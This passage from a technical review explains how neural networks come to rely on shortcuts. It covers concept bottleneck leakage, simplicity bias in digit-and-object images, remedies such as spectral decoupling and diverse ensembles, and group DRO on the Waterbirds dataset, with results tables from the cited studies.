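Koh and colleagues tested the models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts graded by radiologists. They then built a harder version of the bird task, similar to the Waterbirds dataset, by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new scene. In training, each species was paired with one kind of scene. At test time they shuffled the pairings, so robins that had always appeared against the sky might appear on grass. The X-ray column gives the root mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 3.

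| Network | Birds, % wrong | X-rays, error in grade | Birds with shuffled backgrounds, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5 | 0.441 | 62.7 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 0.418 | 48.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 0.418 | 49.6 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 0.435 | 48.2 |
| Concept loss without a bottleneck | 16.2 | 0.425 | – |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. When the backgrounds changed, all three bottleneck models had error rates 13 to 15 points lower than the ordinary network's.

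The bottleneck does not, however, stop a network from using the background. Annotators had disagreed about individual photographs, so Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels. A network could therefore recognise the scene, look up the species that goes with it, and output that species' concepts without looking at the bird. This rule fits the training data perfectly, but it is more complicated than reading the concepts from the bird. Many species have black wings, so a network that predicts "black wings" from the background has to learn a list of unrelated scenes instead of just recognising the wings. Koh and colleagues give a similar explanation, that sharing concepts among species weakens the link between each concept and any one background. In effect, the concept labels make the architecture favour the intended rule.

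The preference was only partly effective. The bottleneck models still misidentified the species in nearly half the photographs. They also got about 7% of concept predictions wrong, or roughly eight per photograph, compared with about 3% on the original bird photographs.

The last row of the table shows a network trained with the same concept labels in an auxiliary loss but no bottleneck. It was the most accurate network on ordinary bird photographs. Koh and colleagues left it out of their later tests because a user cannot correct its concepts, so their results do not separate the effects of the bottleneck and the concept labels on background reliance.

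The main practical attraction of the design is *intervention*, in which a person replaces a predicted concept with its true value and f recomputes the label. Correcting two concepts reduced the error on X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But for a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, evidently because its concept neurons had come to represent something other than the concepts they were named after.

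### How a score can carry more than its concept

A concept label is 0 or 1, but the neuron's output is usually a score between the two. *Leakage* occurs when these scores carry information that the concepts do not. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts can't be used to tell them apart.

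Suppose f computes the probability of a cat as σ(100 × (fur − tail)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Without leakage, g gives every animal 0.99 for both concepts, so f outputs 0.5 every time. If g leaks, it gives cats 0.99 for fur and 0.95 for tail, and dogs the reverse. The difference of 0.04 becomes an input to σ of 4 for cats and −4 for dogs, so f identifies the animal with 98% confidence.

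| | Label loss | Concept loss | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores always 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0.713 |
| Scores differ by 0.04 | 0.018 | 0.061 | 0.079 |

The leaking network has the lower joint training loss unless λ exceeds (0.693 − 0.018)/(0.061 − 0.020), which is about 16. Even a larger λ may not prevent leaking. If the scores are 0.99 and 0.989, and f multiplies their difference by 4,000 instead of 100, the label loss is the same, but λ would have to exceed about 670. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds.

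Rounding both scores to 1 would destroy the code, and so would an intervention. The dog's scores are 0.95 for fur and 0.99 for tail. If a user confirms that the dog has fur and sets that score to 1, the difference becomes +0.01, and f, which had classified the dog correctly, now gives a 73% probability that the animal is a cat.

### Leakage without joint training

In this example, g learned the code because the label loss rewarded it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage occurs even in sequential training, where g is finished before f sees any labels. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false. The concepts' true values allowed at most 50% accuracy, but the sequential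 model reached 69%.

The scores were informative because they reflect how much an image looks like a 4 or a 5, which varies systematically among the other digits. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction of variation in the images, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect geometrically, as a projection of the data onto a few dimensions that keeps some of its structure. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random planes through the space of images, leak information in this way, and that adding more of them leaks more information.

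They also tested what happens when a concept is missing. The label was positive if at least two of three independent yes/no concepts were true, but the joint bottleneck model had neurons for only two of them. The score was how often a model ranked a random positive example above a random negative one. A model given only the true values of two concepts can score at most 0.875. In a quarter of such pairs, both examples have one of the two concepts true and the other false, so the model can only guess, which gives 1 − ¼ × ½. The joint bottleneck model scored 0.999 because its two neurons also encoded most of the information it needed about the third concept.

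Havasi and colleagues measured the damage on the bird photographs by comparing *soft* models, which pass scores to f, with *hard* ones, which pass only zeros and ones. For concept accuracy, they counted a photograph as correct only if the model got all 112 concepts right.

| Model | Species correct | All concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Soft, sequential | 73.9% | 46.1% |
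| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% |

With λ = 0.01, the joint model classified the species correctly in four out of five photographs but almost never predicted every concept correctly. Interventions made the sequential and joint soft models worse, and these models still made mistakes when a user supplied all the concepts. The hard models improved with each correction.

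The table overstates the benefit of hard concepts alone. The independent soft model and the plain hard model train g on the same concept loss, so leakage cannot explain the gap between 48.1% and 68.0%. Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60, and they gave the hard model a more flexible f. The comparison among joint models and the intervention results are better evidence of leakage.

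### Remedies and their costs

Hard concepts close the channel used in the cat and dog example, but they also discard useful information. If g predicts each concept separately, it can give high probabilities to both fur and scales, and sampling zeros and ones from those predictions will sometimes produce an animal with both. The autoregressive model in the table avoids this by predicting the concepts in sequence, basing each prediction on the concepts before it. It nearly matched the best soft model at predicting species, but its total training time was roughly five times as long. When predicting warning scores for hospital patients, it was slightly more accurate than every soft model but took about seven times as long to train.

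If the list of concepts is incomplete, changing how the network predicts them doesn't help. A *side channel* lets the network also pass some unnamed features to f. Koh and colleagues had warned that a user could no longer intervene cleanly, because the side channel might carry the same concept the user was correcting. In Mahinpei and colleagues' three-concept task, an extra neuron did not reliably represent the missing concept and sometimes duplicated the named ones. Havasi and colleagues had more success with side channels of 20 or 100 yes/no features. Interventions remained about as effective as with a full list of concepts, except when the bird model had only one or two groups of concepts. The size of the side channel's contribution also shows how much the named concepts leave out.

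*Concept embeddings* replace each score with a vector. Correcting a concept swaps one vector for another, and both depend on the image, so the extra information survives the correction. This gives up on preventing leakage and tries to make it harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defends that aim. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that leaks nothing will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper proposes an auxiliary loss that replaces all the predicted concepts with the true ones during training and penalises errors in the resulting label:

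L_int = L_label(f(g(x) with concepts set to c), y).

The label predictor then has to respond correctly to interventions but can still use other information. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 unnamed neurons and this loss identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, against 47.6% for an independent bottleneck, and it benefited more from interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 2.0 without the added loss.

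These results are a good reason to tolerate leakage when the goal is an accurate model that users can correct. They are much weaker evidence about which rule the model follows when training cues stop working. The tests used ordinary bird photographs, in which the background may be a useful cue, and 500 unnamed neurons have ample capacity to pass that cue on. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general, though they are the main concern for a designer who chose a bottleneck to keep a shortcut out.

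### Measuring leakage

A model can predict a concept accurately and still leak other information through its score for that concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" to help it recognise men. The paper's LEAK score compares how well the learned concepts and the true ones predict the label, starting with the concepts least related to the label and adding the others in turn. Any advantage for the learned concepts counts as leakage.

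Other measures use mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the cat and dog example, with equal numbers of each, the true value of "fur" carries no information about the label, while its score carries one bit, enough to determine it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies a measure of this excess information to four architectures, averaging over concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, concept embeddings 0.098 and a probabilistic variant 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts determine the label. The comparison used one training run per architecture, so the gap between concept embeddings and the probabilistic variant may not mean much.

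*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly, by shuffling the concept values so that they lose their meaning. A model that relies on that meaning should fall to chance accuracy, so any accuracy above chance is leakage. A "label-free" bottleneck, which takes its concepts from an image-and-text model instead of human annotators, leaked strongly because it passes continuous scores to f. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

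### Concept layers in language models

A list of concepts cannot contain everything a language model needs to choose its next word, so models that predict through named concepts always need a side channel for the remaining information. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with a layer of unnamed neurons beside it. Their concepts were simple categories, such as positive and negative reviews or the topics of news stories. To stop the unnamed layer from duplicating the concepts, they trained a linear classifier to detect the concepts in that layer's output, while an auxiliary loss trained the layer to make the classifier's predictions uniform.

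They then turned one concept neuron up, turned the others off, and checked whether the model wrote text of the chosen kind.

| Text | Success without the added loss | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, SST2 | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 69% | 95% |
| News, four topics | 52% | 85% |
| DBpedia, fourteen categories | 21% | 76% |

The concept neurons' accuracy in recognising a text's category differed by at most half a percentage point with and without the added loss. Without it, however, the model could detect the concept in one layer and generate text from the other. On film reviews, the added loss raised the perplexity of the generated text, as measured by another language model, from 59 to 116. Perplexity changed little on the other three datasets.

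Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took the idea much further. Their model, Steerling-8B, has over 33,000 named concepts and many more unnamed ones, and trained on 1.2 trillion tokens of text that an automatic system had labelled. Just before the output layer, it splits the internal vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, u is the same for the unnamed ones, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the three parts' contributions to each word's score add up exactly. The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller training runs, the share of the prediction that went through concepts instead of the remainder grew with scale.

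This "bottleneck" restricts nothing when the model is in use. Since ε is defined as h − k − u, the three parts always add up to the original h, whatever the concepts are. Three auxiliary losses, added to the ordinary language modelling loss, and some random deletion of ε during training make k and u meaningful. One loss trains the named concepts on their labels, another trains u to capture the rest, and a third penalises covariance between k and u. Covariance measures only linear relationships, and Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that concepts can leak into one another even after training removes all correlation between them. The linear classifier that Sun and colleagues used also misses nonlinear relationships. The labels are also imprecise, because they mark which passage contains a concept but not which word.

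Madsen and colleagues name leakage as a risk of sending predictions through the model's own concept scores. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, tested Steerling-8B and an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It concluded that methods of this kind could not correct language models' errors, even where the internal representations were nearly perfect.

### What the concept labels have to settle

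A bottleneck limits how many numbers reach the label predictor, but only weakly limits how much information they carry. Eight yes/no values can give each of 200 bird species its own code, and Koh and colleagues' models had 112 values. Only the concept labels make a neuron stand for black wings rather than for part of such a code.

Independent training with hard concepts gives the strongest protection here, because f learns from the true concepts and so cannot learn a code. But it does not control how g recognises a concept. Suppose the company that sorts letters adds a bottleneck with the single concept "mentions a deadline". If every urgent letter in the training set mentions a deadline and no routine letter does, then red envelopes predict deadlines perfectly. The concept predictor can learn to rely on the envelope, in which case the model will sort letters exactly as before, while predicting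 a deadline for every red one. There is no leakage, because the concept's predicted value carries only the information its label carried.

Routine letters that mention a deadline, in their usual white envelopes, would expose the mistake. They become disambiguating data only when someone labels the concept, because for the original task, text and envelope still agree on whether each letter is urgent. The features shared by bird species served the same purpose, at least in part, in Koh and colleagues' experiment. A designer who wants this benefit must choose concepts that vary separately from the shortcut, which requires some idea of what the shortcut is.

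## Images with two predictive features, one simple and one complex

Concept labels specify which features of an image a network should use. Without them, the network learns from the final label alone, and when two features predict that label equally well, it tends to rely on the simpler one. Researchers have used artificial images with one simple and one complex feature to measure this simplicity bias and to test penalties and architectural changes meant to counter it.

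### A digit and an object in one image

For *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined two small pictures into each image. One class combines a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label. The digits are very easy to tell apart, and the vehicles are harder, but a standard image network trained on the photographs alone classifies 95.4% of them correctly.

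Suppose the designers want the network to classify the object, so relying on the digit is the unintended rule. Shah and colleagues trained four standard networks on 50,000 of these images. They made generalization sets by replacing one half of each test image with the same half of another random image, so that the replaced half carried no information about the label. The table gives a ranking score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

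| Network | Ordinary images | Objects randomised | Digits randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The networks ignored the objects completely. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same result.

To define simplicity precisely, Shah and colleagues also built datasets of numbers. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly using that feature alone. Their simplest feature needs one piece, and the complex ones need four or six. Networks used only the simplest feature even when the data contained 249 complex ones. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had not ignored those features because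 of limited capacity or too little data. Changing the optimiser, adding dropout or weight decay, and rescaling the initial weights made no difference to this bias, but starting from a network that had already learned the complex features reduced it somewhat.

The bias can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In one dataset, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of 49 complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on the test set, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings. They scored between 98% and nearly 100% on the training set, so they must have memorised most of the examples for which the simple feature predicted the wrong label.

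Shah and colleagues tried two common remedies. The first, which they tested only on the datasets of numbers, was to average the predictions of several independently trained networks. When the simple feature was right 75% of the time, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy, because every network used that feature and made the same mistakes. The second was adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to cause errors. On the digit-and-object images, this raised accuracy on such altered images from zero to at least 98%, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the objects.

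### Gradient starvation and spectral decoupling

One explanation is *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that frequent features can slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea for features that differ in strength.

Let the label y be 1 or −1 and let ŷ be the network's output, whose sign is its prediction. The usual classification loss for one example is log(1 + e^(−yŷ)), and the strength with which the example pushes on the output is

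1/(1 + e^(yŷ)).

This is 0.5 at the start of training, when ŷ is near zero. Once the network has used the digit to bring yŷ to 5, it falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. Using the object as well could still make the prediction more robust, but the examples the network would learn it from now contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified model of a wide network with two coupled features. Strengthening the dominant feature reduces how much the trained network responds to the other one. They proposed an auxiliary loss called *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the outputs:

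Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢŷᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σ ŷᵢ².

The penalty stops the network from reducing its loss by growing more confident in the easy feature. If that feature is sometimes wrong, the remaining errors keep pushing the network to learn other features. In the simplified model, the penalty removes the coupling between features exactly.

The experiment used images of coloured digits, and the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Because 25% of the labels were wrong, a classifier that used only the digit's shape could be at most 75% accurate. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the batch they came from, but in only 10% of the test images.

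| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary loss, greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Removing the colour worked best, but it requires knowing that colour is the shortcut. The formula for the spectral decoupling penalty doesn't require this knowledge, but Pezeshki and colleagues chose its settings by accuracy on the test images, where colour usually misleads, so they still used disambiguating data. They describe the result as only a probe of what the penalty can do.

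The penalised network still used colour as a shortcut. Shown only colour, it did as badly as the ordinary network, with 9.4% accuracy. Its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape usually outweighed colour when both were present. On photographs of faces, a variant of the penalty raised accuracy at recognising blond men, who were rare in the training set, from 40% to 83%. That variant adds a target value for the outputs and needed four settings tuned separately for the two hair colours.

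The digit-and-object images are a harder case because the digit always predicts the label. With λ = 0.1, the penalised loss for an example is lowest when yŷ is about 1.63. The network can reach that value on every example using the digit alone. The gradient is then zero, so training does not push the network to use the object. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also notes that the penalty depends on the simple feature not being perfectly predictive.

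### A proof for one shortcut

Pezeshki and colleagues' theory treats the network as approximately linear in its weights. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small network without that simplification. The network has one hidden layer and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small batches of examples.

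An input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as XOR. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label in most training examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label on its own, so a network has to combine them, while the shortcut predicts the label directly. Early in training, the weights for both rules grow by similar multiples at each step, but the shortcut's weights are already larger by a factor of roughly √d and soon dominate the output. Most examples then have a small loss, and the already slow growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

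LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if a network trains on XOR with a shortcut for as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without one, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. The proof applies when d is large and the share of examples that contradict the shortcut shrinks towards zero as d grows.

If that share stays fixed, the outcome can change. In simulations with enough contradicting examples, the shortcut's weights grew, then shrank, and some neurons began to learn XOR. The network kept the shortcut in other neurons, much as Ahuja and colleagues' transformers kept subnetworks for both grammatical rules. For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derived the rate at which the XOR weight grows once the shortcut has levelled off. If a share s of the examples contradicts the shortcut, the rate is

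2s(1 − s) log((1 − s)/s).

This gives 0.40 when 10% of examples contradict the shortcut, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. When no examples contradict it, as in the digit-and-object images, the XOR weight does not grow.

### When more data changes the preferred feature

A compression account reaches a similar conclusion without following the steps of training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, suppose that a network behaves as if it were choosing the shortest description of the labels. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For N training examples, its expected length is

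K + N·D,

where K is the number of bits needed to state the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per example, compared with perfect knowledge of the label probabilities. (The bits that no rule could save are the same for every rule, so they drop out.)

Suppose a classifier of water birds and land birds could use three rules. A rule based on the background takes 200 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per example. A rule based on the bird's shape takes 2,000 bits to describe and needs 0.05 extra bits per example. A third rule also infers where each photograph was taken and uses the mix of species there. It takes 12,000 bits to describe and needs no extra bits per example.

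| Rule | 1,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 500,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | **500** | 6,200 | 150,200 |
| Bird's shape | 2,050 | **3,000** | 27,000 |
| Shape and location | 12,000 | 12,000 | **12,000** |

The preference switches from background to shape at (2,000 − 200)/(0.3 − 0.05) = 7,200 examples. It switches again at 200,000, when the savings from using location equal the added length of the longer rule. Designers who want a classifier that works in new places therefore need between 7,200 and 200,000 examples of this kind, because fewer or more would give them the wrong one. Ahuja and colleagues found a similar switch between 12 and 120 sentence patterns when they compared grammars.

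Marty and colleagues tested the account on coloured digits, some with small watermarks that also predicted the label but took many examples to learn. They varied how reliable and how complex the features were, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted switching points and those of trained networks. However, the networks switched gradually and used both features near the switching point.

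To estimate K, they trained networks on one feature at a time and added up each network's excess loss until it had learned the feature. A feature is therefore "simple" if that kind of network learns it quickly. The account is good at predicting when a network will change features, but it doesn't explain why colour is quicker to learn than shape.

It also explains why more data would not help with the digit-and-object images. If both features predict the label perfectly, D is zero for each, and the digit is preferred for every N because its description is shorter. In Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, a switch to the complex feature is possible in principle because the simple feature left the label undetermined for 10% of examples. This adds 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. On this account, the networks would have switched only if a complex rule took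 less than 4,000 bits more to describe than the simple one.

### Training several models to disagree

If one model reliably learns the digit, a designer can train two and penalise them for being similar. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) penalises alignment between the models' input gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the output. In the two-feature model from the start of the report, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). Two copies of the shortcut (0, 1) have a dot product of 1, while the shortcut and the intended rule (1, 0) have a dot product of 0, so a penalty on the squared dot product favours the second pair. But (3, −2) and (0.4, 0.6) also fit the data and have a dot product of 0, so two models can avoid the penalty even if neither is the intended one.

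Other losses compare the models' predictions. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, train K copies of part of a network with the total loss

(1/K) Σ ℓᵢ − λ · 1/(K(K − 1)) · Σ D(pᵢ, pⱼ),

where ℓᵢ is the main loss of copy i, pᵢ is its predicted probabilities, and the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different copies. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

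D(p, q) = Σ p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)), summed over the classes c.

For an image that combines a 0 with a truck, D is 0 if both models follow the digit and give the car class a probability of 0.9. If one of them instead follows the object and gives the car class 0.1, D is 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76, in both directions, and the total loss falls by 1.76λ. On an ordinary training image, the same disagreement would mean one model was wrong, and that model's label loss would rise from 0.11 to 2.30. The disagreement term is therefore most useful on unlabelled images in which the features conflict.

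Shamsi and colleagues adapt a trained classifier to blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs using only unlabelled images. They do this by making its predictions more confident, so ℓ is the uncertainty of the predictions. Five runs of an existing method with different seeds ended with almost the same uncertainty, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Training several copies of the classifier with loss terms that make them differ, then averaging their predictions, improved accuracy by one to four percentage points in most settings. Averaging helps when models differ randomly, but it does not choose between two rules. If one model classifies by the digit and another by the object, their predictions for the image of a 0 with a truck average to 0.5.

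Choosing among models that fit the training labels in different ways requires further information. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduces DivDis, which first trains such models using unlabelled data from the setting where the chosen model will be used, then picks one using a few labels from that setting. D-BAT, a 2022 method by Pagliardini and colleagues, also needs data from outside the training distribution on which to make models disagree. Teney and colleagues make the general point that generalising to a new distribution requires information beyond ordinary training examples.

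These few labels are disambiguating data, and a designer who trains the candidates first needs far fewer of them. A network might need thousands of labelled images in which the digit and object conflict to learn to recognise trucks, but one correctly labelled image of a 0 with a truck is enough to tell a digit model from an object model. This works only if the intended rule is among the candidates.

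### Activation functions as a source of the bias

Gradient starvation explains the simplicity bias as a result of training, but Teney and other colleagues have argued that much of it comes from the architecture. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), they examined untrained networks with random weights. Networks built from ReLUs, the common activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, mostly computed simple functions. Other activation functions, such as sine waves, could bias networks towards more complex ones. On this view, a designer can adjust the simplicity bias by changing the architecture.

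*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) searched for activation functions suited to particular tasks. The learned functions did better than ReLUs on tables of numbers, on some arithmetic tasks and in cases of shortcut learning, where a bias towards more complex functions was useful. For ordinary image classification, the best learned functions were almost the same as the standard ones.

Shah and colleagues had also tested four activation functions (ReLU, two close variants of it and the smooth function tanh) with each of three optimisers. Networks trained with all twelve combinations relied only on the simplest feature. However, all four functions rise steadily, so the experiment did not include the kinds that Teney and colleagues found to favour complexity.

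A more complex function is not necessarily the intended one. For example, a network could use the exact shape of each pen stroke in the digit, which is more complex than telling 0 from 1 but has nothing to do with trucks. A search for a better activation function also needs a score to improve. If that score comes from held-out images in which digit and object agree, it does not favor networks that use the object over networks that use the digit.

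### Blocking the directions a network has already used

Another architectural approach is to train a network, find out what it relies on, and stop the next network from using it. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously defined simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and proved that these networks have it. Such networks depend on only a few directions in the input, and the researchers proposed removing those directions from the input before training a second network.

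Yunis applies the idea to every layer. The singular vectors of a layer's weight matrix are directions in its input, ranked by how strongly the layer responds to them. After each round of training, Yunis adds the top three from each layer to a list V and trains a new network from scratch. At every step, the new network's gradient G for that layer is replaced by

G(I − VVᵀ),

which removes the part of the update that lies along the listed directions. The same projection applies to the weights. This is an exclusion, but the designer does not have to know what the blocked directions represent.

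Yunis tested the method on the digit-and-object images with a four-layer network. In the first rounds, swapping the digits between classes caused almost 100% error, and swapping the objects changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the objects caused more than 60% error, so the networks had come to rely on them heavily. This shift was visible in the first layer's directions, which began as detectors for 0 and 1, then picked out finer and finer details of the digits, and finally extended to the objects when little usable information about the digits remained.

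This changed the rule the network learned, which Shah and colleagues' remedies had not done. However, error on ordinary test images also rose from round to round. The method also provides no criterion for choosing which round's network to keep. Someone who did not already know that the object was the intended feature would have no reason to prefer a later, less accurate network.

The constraint stopped working on larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten networks on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, and tested how well a simple classifier could use their internal features to label images from CIFAR-100, a different dataset with 100 classes.

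| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten networks with different random seeds | 29.8% |
| Ten networks with earlier directions blocked | 30.4% |
| Ten networks with a diversity loss | 35.7% |

Blocking directions gave no clear gain over changing the random seed, probably because a network can store the same feature in a perpendicular direction and later layers can adjust. The constraint limits where a feature appears in the weights but not what the network computes.

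The diversity loss in the last row avoids this problem by comparing which images produce similar internal activity in the new network and in an earlier one. It penalises the new network if the two patterns of similarity match. Rearranging the neurons does not change these patterns, so the new network has to represent the images differently to avoid the penalty.

The same diversity loss did not help language models. Yunis trained ensembles of six small transformers on simple stories and measured their loss on Wikipedia articles in simple English. Yunis also tried diversity losses that acted on the models' predictions or gave more weight to words that an earlier model had predicted poorly.

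| How later models differ from earlier ones | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Random seed only | 7.68 |
| Penalty on similar internal activity, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Reward for different predictions, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| More weight on earlier models' errors, two versions | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight where earlier models were uncertain, two versions | 7.65 |

The differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Yunis found that the penalty on internal activity made the models' internal activity less similar, but the gradients of their prediction loss stayed as similar as before. The models had lowered the penalty without learning to predict differently. Losses on the predictions cannot fail in that way, but they do not reliably distinguish useful differences from mistakes.

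The test may also have been too hard to reveal a benefit. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, 7.68 corresponds to a perplexity of over 2,000, so all the ensembles predicted the Wikipedia text poorly. Unlike the digit-and-object images, the stories also contain no known pair of competing features, so a lower loss would not have shown that a model had stopped using a shortcut.

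## Bird photographs with misleading backgrounds

The shortcut in the digit-and-object images was always right, but shortcuts in real photographs usually have exceptions. Most pictures of gulls show water, but a few show a gull on a lawn. The Waterbirds dataset reproduces this situation under controlled conditions, and researchers often use it to test ways to keep a network from relying on the background.

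### Four groups of photographs

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. The task is to tell water birds, such as gulls and pelicans, from land birds. In the training set, 95% of the water birds appear on an ocean or lake, and 95% of the land birds in a forest.

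| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Land birds | 184 | 3,498 |

*Worst-group accuracy* is a network's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it classifies worst. A network that classified images using only the background would be right on 95% of the training images, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Judging by the background misclassifies the 240 training images with mismatched backgrounds, so it fits the training data almost, but not quite, as well as the intended rule. A large network can fit all the data by judging most images by the background and memorising the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happens. They took a ResNet-50 image network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly. On test images, its average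 accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%.

### Training for the worst group

Let L_g(f) be the average loss on group g. Ordinary training minimises the average of these losses, weighted by group size. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the largest of them:

max over g of L_g(f).

They call this *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimization). The algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, and updates the network on the weighted losses. The largest group loss equals the average loss plus the gap between them, so group DRO amounts to adding that gap as an auxiliary loss with λ = 1.

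The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under three training settings.

| Setting | Ordinary, training images | Group DRO, training images | Ordinary, test images | Group DRO, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Weight decay 10,000 times stronger | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

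Under the standard setting, both networks fit every training image. Every group's loss and gradient are then close to zero, so giving a group a larger weight changes almost nothing. Memorising the 56 water birds on land reduces the group DRO loss as much as learning to recognise water birds does. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, both methods scored 41.1% under this setting. On Waterbirds, group DRO already led by 17 points, perhaps because the weights affected training before the losses approached zero.

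Strong weight decay or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example. Ordinary training then fits the small groups poorly, which group DRO prevents. Weight decay without group DRO lowered worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, which suggests that it made the network rely more on the background.

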